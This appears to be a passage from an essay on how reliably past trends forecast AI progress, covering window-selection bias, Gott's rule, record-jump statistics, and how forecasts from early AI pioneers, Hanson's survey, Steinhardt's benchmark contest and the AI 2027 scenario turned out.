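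Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that trends sometimes break and that their model has no term for this, but their data contain several clear breaks, so the measured errors already include the effect. They think breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting impossible. That is a fair conclusion about an average technology, but it is less reassuring for AI, where there are specific reasons to expect a break. Limits on training compute could slow progress, and AI could speed it up by accelerating its own research.

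### Choosing the window after seeing the fast stretch

The formula also assumes that the forecaster chose the length of the record without looking at the data. People usually start talking about acceleration because recent progress looks fast, and then measure the trend from when it sped up. This selects for periods of good luck as well as periods with a high underlying rate.

We can calculate the size of this bias for a trend that never changes. If transistor prices have a true drift of 0.50 a year and noise of 0.24, 14 years of data can be divided into seven two-year periods. The average noise over two years has a standard deviation of 0.24/√2, or 0.17. The highest of seven independent draws is typically 1.35 standard deviations above the mean, so the fastest period will appear to have a drift of about 0.73. Prices will appear to halve every 11 months instead of every 17. Projecting the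 faster rate for five years overstates progress about threefold.

Ho and colleagues showed in simulations that searching for the date when a trend bends can cause the same mistake. Choosing which measure to report is a second kind of selection. Among dozens of AI benchmarks, progress will speed up on a few by chance in any given year, and people write about those.

Analysts can reduce the bias by reporting the result for every reasonable starting date, which matters a great deal for series such as OpenAI's pretraining loss. They can also fix a trend and test it against later models, which cannot have influenced the choice of window. The recent trends in Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizon both did well on this test in 2026. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the change of pace in 2024, though these tests projected the trends less than a year ahead.

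Always using the longest record also leads to errors. In October 2011, a trend fitted to sequencing costs since 2001 would have projected a fall of about 61% a year. That is closer than the 82% projected from the recent window, but still far from the 22% that followed. In 2008, the longest record would have given a projection that missed the burst almost entirely. A shorter window is easier to justify when something other than the data marks its start, such as the switch to new sequencing machines or the arrival of reasoning models. Even then, knowing why the rate changed is not enough to predict how long the new rate will last.

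### Gott's rule

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a way to estimate how long something will last from its present age alone. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, by the physicist Carlton Caves, recounts how Gott thought of it at the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the Wall was eight years old. Gott assumed that the visit came at no special moment in the Wall's existence, so it had a 50% chance of falling in the middle half. At the start of that half, the Wall's remaining life would be three times its age, and at the end it would be one third of its age. Gott therefore gave a 50% chance that the Wall would stand for between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later.

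If a phenomenon has lasted *A* years, the rule gives a probability of *A*/(*A* + *x*) that it will last at least another *x* years. Its 95% range for the remaining duration is *A*/39 to 39*A* years.

| | Trend begun in late 2012 | Trend begun in April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Age in December 2026 | 14 years | 2.7 years |
| 50% range for its end | 2031 to 2068 | Late 2027 to early 2035 |
| 95% range for its end | April 2027 to about 2570 | Within a month to about 2130 |
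| Chance of at least five more years | 74% | 35% |

The rule reflects a sensible intuition that a trend with a short history deserves less confidence than one with a long history. But its ranges are so wide that they support few firm conclusions, and they depend on what counts as the start of the trend.

In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), Caves objects mainly that the rule ignores everything else a forecaster knows. Caves argues that assuming we observe something at no special time does not by itself justify any prediction from its known age, and that nothing justifies using the rule indiscriminately. For example, the rule would give a 90-year-old an even chance of reaching 180, which is obviously wrong because we know how long people live.

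Bayesian reasoning can produce this rule, but only if we start by assuming that the total duration is as likely to lie between one and ten years as between ten and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. That assumption is reasonable for someone who knows nothing about the time scale, but we know that spending on AI training cannot keep growing at its present rate far into the 2030s. The trend in training compute is therefore very unlikely to last until 2068, however long it has already lasted. The present is also not a random moment, since unusually fast recent progress has led people to ask how long the trend will last.

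### How often records jump

A smooth trend can also be a poor guide to the next result, because records advance in steps of very different sizes. *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (Erdil and Sevilla, 2023) measures these steps in 1,731 records from 25 speedrunning categories, and in 1,552 improvements on 435 machine-learning benchmarks up to November 2021. Speedrunners compete to finish a video game as quickly as possible, which produces unusually long series of records.

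In both sets, improvements tend to get smaller as records accumulate. For machine learning, the typical size of the *n*th improvement, measured in log-odds, is proportional to *n*^(−0.57), so the tenth improvement on a benchmark is about a quarter as large as the first. Because this pattern describes progress per record, the yearly pace can still rise if records come more often.

Individual improvements vary widely around this pattern. The top of the 95% range for the next improvement is about 54 times the bottom. Erdil and Sevilla estimate that improvements ten times as large as those of the recent past occur about once in 50 records. A leap of that size is unlikely on any particular benchmark, but we would expect about 30 of them among 1,552 improvements. One such leap is therefore weak evidence that the whole field has sped up.

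The study also tests the idea that records are just the best of many random attempts. If attempts came at a constant rate, each record would take much longer to beat than the last. A result in the top 10% takes about ten more attempts to beat, and one in the top 5% takes about 20. The gaps between real records stay roughly constant or grow slowly, so either people learn from earlier records or they put in more and more effort.

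Erdil and Sevilla found no sign of a limit to how far errors could fall on machine-learning benchmarks, and concluded that most benchmarks were far from saturated. Many popular ones have since become saturated. The data series they studied were very short, with at most 13 improvements each, and it is hard to tell from early data where a limit lies.

Lasting changes of pace were rarer than single jumps. A few of the 25 speedrunning series switched from slow to fast progress, and none did so more than once, although each had at least 50 records. Erdil and Sevilla had too few examples to model these changes, so their estimate of one large jump in 50 does not cover lasting changes of pace.

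## Past AI forecasts that projected the recent pace

Researchers have forecast human-level AI since the 1950s, and sceptics often cite the first optimists' failures as a reason to distrust projections that today's fast progress will continue. But people who expected slow progress to continue were also wrong, and several forecasts from the past five years were too low.

### Early optimism, 1956 to 1973

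In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which meant between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he estimated 1978, and in 1970 he estimated about 1994, so the wait he expected had grown from 20 years in 1959 to 24 in 1970.

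Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced such predictions to their original sources and found that the excitement was real but that some of the most famous quotations exaggerate it. Simon wrote in 1960 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. The same article claimed that a robot called Shakey could travel about the Moon for months, though it could barely get down a straight corridor.

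Many researchers were less optimistic than Good. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later. AI Impacts points out that the median answer, 50 years, was longer than the median in recent surveys. That median implied 2022, which was too early but closer than any of Good's dates.

AI was only a few years old when its founders made these forecasts, so they had no long series of test scores to extrapolate. Some believed that a program that mastered chess would reveal the principles behind all intelligence. Chess programs did improve steadily until they beat the world champion, but this progress did not produce the other abilities. The early failures are therefore better evidence against treating one task as a measure of all intelligence than against extrapolating test scores.

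Some contemporaries saw the difficulty. Muehlhauser finds that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 critique of AI was largely correct, for roughly the right reasons, and that AI researchers hardly responded to it. In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested that pattern recognition might need a different type of computer, in which groups of components would share each function. Neural networks later worked in much this way, though on ordinary digital chips. Shannon also warned that people's forecasts tend to be too conservative because they extrapolate in a straight line while technology grows exponentially.

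### The expert-system boom of the 1980s

Expert systems were programs that imitated specialists' decisions on narrow tasks. One configured computer orders for Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company about $40 million a year by 1986. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

Muehlhauser thinks the hype of this period was mainly about such commercial programs. A collection of 65 published forecasts of human-level AI contains only three published between 1971 and 1992, all of which extrapolated computing power rather than the success of expert systems. Many researchers remembered the earlier disappointment, and at a 1984 panel, near the height of the boom, they introduced the term "AI winter" to warn of what might follow if expectations stayed too high.

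The boom's cause was also a reason to doubt that it would last. Minsky and the AI researcher Roger Schank argued in 1984 that expert systems mostly used 20-year-old techniques, which cheaper computers had made practical. Companies could profit from applying those techniques to more tasks, but progress beyond narrow tasks would need new methods. The industry's growth was therefore a poor measure of progress towards general intelligence.

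### Projecting slow progress: Hanson's survey

In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson, a former AI researcher, asked people with 20 years' experience in a branch of AI how much of the distance to human ability it had covered over those 20 years, rather than asking them to predict future progress. *AI Progress Estimate* reports that the typical answer at a conference on probability methods was 5% to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration.

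If a field covers a fraction *f* of the distance in 20 years and keeps the same pace, the whole distance takes 20/*f* years, which leaves 20/*f* − 20 years to go.

| Distance covered in 20 years | Years for the whole distance | Years remaining | Date, counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 | 1,980 | 3992 |
| 5% | 400 | 380 | 2392 |
| 10% | 200 | 180 | 2192 |
| 20% | 100 | 80 | 2092 |

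Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* calculates a median date of 2392 from all the answers Hanson collected up to 2017. The same calculation on a larger 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers gives 2056.

Much of this difference comes from how long people had worked in their fields. In the 2016 survey, answers from the eight respondents with at least 20 years' experience implied a date of 2162, while those from the 69 with less than ten years implied 2044. Newcomers may overestimate recent progress, or progress may have sped up, so that experienced researchers were averaging over more slow years.

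Suppose a field's pace doubles every five years and it has covered 10% of the distance in the past 20. If we write its progress as *c*2^(*t*/5), with *t* = 0 today, those 20 years covered *c*(1 − 2⁻⁴), or 0.94*c*, so the remaining 90% is 8.4*c*. Covering that would take 180 years at the average pace of the past 20 years, 84 at the average pace of the past five, and only 16 if the pace keeps doubling. The doubling time is invented, but the example shows how much Hanson's dates depend on assuming a constant pace.

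That assumption failed almost immediately. Hanson published the first answers in August 2012, shortly before AlexNet won the ImageNet contest. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists later answers by year. All three respondents from 2012 who mentioned acceleration reported none, while four of the six from 2014 to 2016 reported some. Of those four, one saw it only in the previous two or three years, and two saw it only in the previous five.

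Hanson asked about each field as researchers had defined it 20 years before, which sensibly avoided selecting areas that had since done well. But projecting the fields separately did not account for the possibility that one method would improve many of them at once. In 2013 Claire Cardie estimated that natural language processing had come 20% of the way to human level in 20 years. At that rate, it would get there in 2093. Since then, language models have rapidly improved at answering questions, writing and programming, all at the same time.

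*Thoughts on short timelines*, a 2018 blog post that cites Hanson, also projected a slow pace. It argued that AI had produced nothing as impressive as AlphaGo's victory in the more than two years since, and put the chance of AI that could do any human intellectual task within ten years at no more than 1% to 2%. That ten-year period has two years left, but AI has progressed faster since 2018 than the lull suggested.

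One commenter replied that almost all gains in AI had come in the past decade, and predicted that AI would pass many impressive tests within ten years, including high-school mathematics. The mathematics prediction came true early. The commenter's reasoning was weaker, because steady exponential growth would also put most of the gains in the latest decade.

### Abilities that AI does not yet have

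Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation works best on tasks AI can already do to some extent. Scores on tasks AI can hardly do at all may stay near zero until a new method arrives, so extrapolating from them works badly. Erdil gives the example of a 2016 table of what AI could and could not do, which omits programming, mathematics and question answering.

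Erdil thinks economists have made this mistake more than once. In 2013 Frey and Osborne reasoned that computers could do only tasks for which a programmer could write rules, which deep learning soon disproved. In 2024 Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. The estimate assumes that language models can help with about 20% of work and that automation is worthwhile for 23% of that, or 4.6% of all work. Even if those figures are right for the models of 2024, they leave out work that only later models can do.

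Erdil prefers to start from the human brain. At about 10¹⁵ operations a second, a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in its first 30 years. AI companies already train models with more than that, but they lack an equally efficient learning algorithm. Erdil assumes that finding one will take a total amount of computing between what researchers have used so far, perhaps 10³⁰ operations, and an upper limit of 10⁴⁵ set by evolution. If every tenfold step is equally likely to be enough, a thousandfold increase by 2030 covers three of the 15 steps, which gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, but thinks the true chance is significantly higher than the resulting 10%.

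The chance depends largely on the upper limit. With a limit of 10³⁵ operations, the same increase would cover three of five steps, giving a 60% chance. Even without a past trend, reasoning from the brain can therefore show that an ability is possible, but it gives only a very imprecise estimate of when the ability will arrive.

### Steinhardt's contest

Short-range forecasts with exact targets are easier to score. In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH (competition problems) and MMLU (exam questions from many subjects). The table shows the first year's results.

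| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising deliberately altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU were both outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. From the 2021 record of 6.9%, the log-odds of the MATH score rose nearly four times as much as predicted. The forecasters had already expected gains to grow each year and the score to reach 52% in 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that surprisingly optimistic.

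The forecast for MATH was 12.7%, and nearly all of the error came from one model, Google's Minerva, which had trained on a large amount of mathematical text. Minerva raised the record from about 7% to 50.3% on the day the forecasts closed, so the forecast would have been too high if they had closed a day earlier.

Forecasts for the second year were better. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, compares them with the results of June 2023, when the MATH record was 69.6%. In July 2022, Steinhardt had given a 41% chance of a score at or below that. The public forecasting site Metaculus did about as well. But the paid forecasters on Hypermind, which ran the contest, again gave a range for MMLU that was far too low.

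In a separate tournament, forecasters with strong records on other subjects at first gave a 5% chance that the MATH score would exceed 55% by 2024. The record was already 69.6% a year before that deadline. These forecasters had overlooked Minerva's result. AI specialists did better, perhaps partly because they knew about it.

Steinhardt had listed improvements that researchers could make, such as larger models and better ways of prompting them. Together these might plausibly add about 14 points, and the actual gain was 19. The list omitted the effect of training larger models on more data, but it included most of the right causes. The contest also supports Erdil's distinction, because forecasts of MATH scores were much worse when models could solve few of the problems than after they could solve half.

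Soon after the 2023 deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could run code scored 84.3% on MATH. The contest did not allow running code, because a program can solve many of these problems by trying every possible answer. By 2025, models scored over 97% on a 500-question version of MATH, compared with the 52% forecast in 2021.

### Reports of a slowdown in late 2024

At the end of 2024, journalists and investors debated whether making models larger had stopped bringing large improvements. *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, published by Understanding AI, summarises the evidence. Bloomberg reported that a new version of Google's Gemini was not meeting internal expectations and that Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.5 Opus. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

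SemiAnalysis disputed this account, saying that Claude 3.5 Opus had turned out well and that Anthropic was using it to produce training data for a smaller, cheaper model. Understanding AI thought both explanations could be partly true. A company with a dramatically better model would probably sell it even at a high price, as OpenAI was doing with o1 at $200 a month.

The reports described a real problem, since OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat at the time. But they were a poor forecast of overall AI progress, because reasoning models were already improving quickly and the pause in pretraining ended in 2026.

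Some forecasters expected no slowdown. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) describes a survey of 421 people conducted from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Respondents expected models to score 88% by the end of 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, but the best score was 81%. They also expected AI companies' revenue to be about half the actual figure. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains that the survey tracked signs of a future in which AI automates its own research. The survey may therefore have attracted people who already expected fast progress.

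### AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming and then AI research, and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that 2027 was the most likely single year for Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, but his median was 2028. Other authors had later medians, and one suggested reading the scenario as faster than about 80% of possible outcomes. People still often treat it as a prediction that superintelligence would arrive in 2027.

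AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) scores the scenario's first year.

| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Growth of the 80% time horizon | Scenario's pace | 0.66 or 1.04 times that pace |

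The last row has two results because the published graph contained an error. The overall estimate was that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Weighting every prediction equally gives 75%, but nearly half of the predictions concerned computing power, so they make up nearly half of that average.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, events take about 1.54 times as long (1/0.65). Events it placed at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, would happen after 32 months, in late 2027. Events at the end of 2027 would move to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the authors' model gave mid-2028 to mid-2030.

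One of the lowest scores was for AI's effect on the speed of research. In a reply to criticism on the blog Second Thoughts, an author explained that this mostly reflected a downward revision to the estimate of AI's effect at the start of 2025, rather than slower growth than predicted.

The authors' forecasts have changed a lot. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported in January 2026 that they expected AI to write code autonomously in the early 2030s. By April, Kokotajlo's median date for automated programming had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

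Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) and questioned their method. They had extrapolated METR's time horizon to the point at which AI could replace programmers, but nobody knows how long a horizon that would require, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

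METR's report on Anthropic then led to a larger change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's central estimates to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put actual progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They all now think AI that can replace a company's entire research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

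This update relies heavily on one assessment of one company. If Anthropic's pace had risen only 1.3-fold, which METR would not find surprising, and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI's contribution would be a factor of 1.24 instead of 1.7. Small differences in the rate of acceleration can change the forecast date substantially. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks shorter forecasts are right but puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

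The scenario scores less well on time horizon. A typical path in the original forecasting model reached about three working weeks (120 hours) at 80% success by the end of 2026. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon in September was about 40 hours, and recent models' 80% horizons have been four to ten times shorter than their 50% horizons. That suggests an 80% horizon of 4 to 10 hours in September, or 8 to 20 hours by the end of the year after one more doubling. At one doubling every four months, reality would be roughly 10 to 16 months behind that path, although it is ahead of the scenario on another measure.

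Other forecasts of very fast progress remain unresolved. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay series that predicted human-level AI by 2027. It rates three major predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that freely available models would fade. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at about 6%.

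### What the better forecasts had in common

A long record did not guarantee a good forecast. Hanson's respondents looked back over 20 years, just as AI was entering a faster period. METR's seven-month doubling trend was based on six years of measurements and was also too slow for 2026.

A growth rate estimated from a very short record could be too fast. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4.9 hours in November 2025, and the table shows what that horizon would be one year later at three growth rates that METR's data supported at the time.

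| Doubling time | Where the rate comes from | Projection for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Since 2019 | 16 hours |
| 4 months | Since late 2023 | 39 hours |
| 89 days | Since 2024, revised tasks | 84 hours |

The latest result, about a working week, is closest to the middle projection, though the comparison covers only one year. Forecasters hesitated to rely fully on the faster rate. Cotra's median forecast of 24 hours by the end of 2026 was already too conservative by early March, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

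Knowing what caused a change helped forecasters more when they could also say what would keep it going. Steinhardt named improvements that researchers could still make, and most of them happened. The known cause of the 1980s boom was a reason to expect it to end.

A precise target makes a forecast's errors easier to detect, although it does not prevent them. The 2021 MATH forecast was very precise but turned out to be very wrong, and forecasters could learn from the error within a year. Hanson's respondents had to estimate the distance to "human level abilities", which nobody could measure, so a mistake in their starting point might never have been noticed.

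### Which forecasts people remember

Famous forecasts are a poor sample for estimating how often such projections fail, because people repeat striking errors and forget cautious or roughly correct forecasts. Muehlhauser notes that most early AI publications made no prediction about the pace of progress, and that sceptics may have had less reason to write one down.

Even a deliberate collection of forecasts can draw on a narrow set of people. About 70% of the 65 forecasts Muehlhauser examined came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. The contractors who assembled the collection worked for an institute with close ties to some of the futurists, and a search among machine-learning researchers might have found quite different views.

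Complete forecasting records are more mixed. State of AI Report, a yearly review that grades all its own predictions, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 predictions. Many of the misses were right about the direction but too early. For example, the 2018 report predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become part of the US-China trade war. The 2019 report marked this as a miss, but it had happened by 2022.

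In the 2016 survey, AI researchers forecast when AI would reach 32 specific milestones, such as writing a high-school essay. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with events about six years later and judged their overall expectations about right. Recent experience has since led forecasters to expect faster progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that experts and superforecasters both expected AI to have a larger impact by 2040 than they had nine months earlier.
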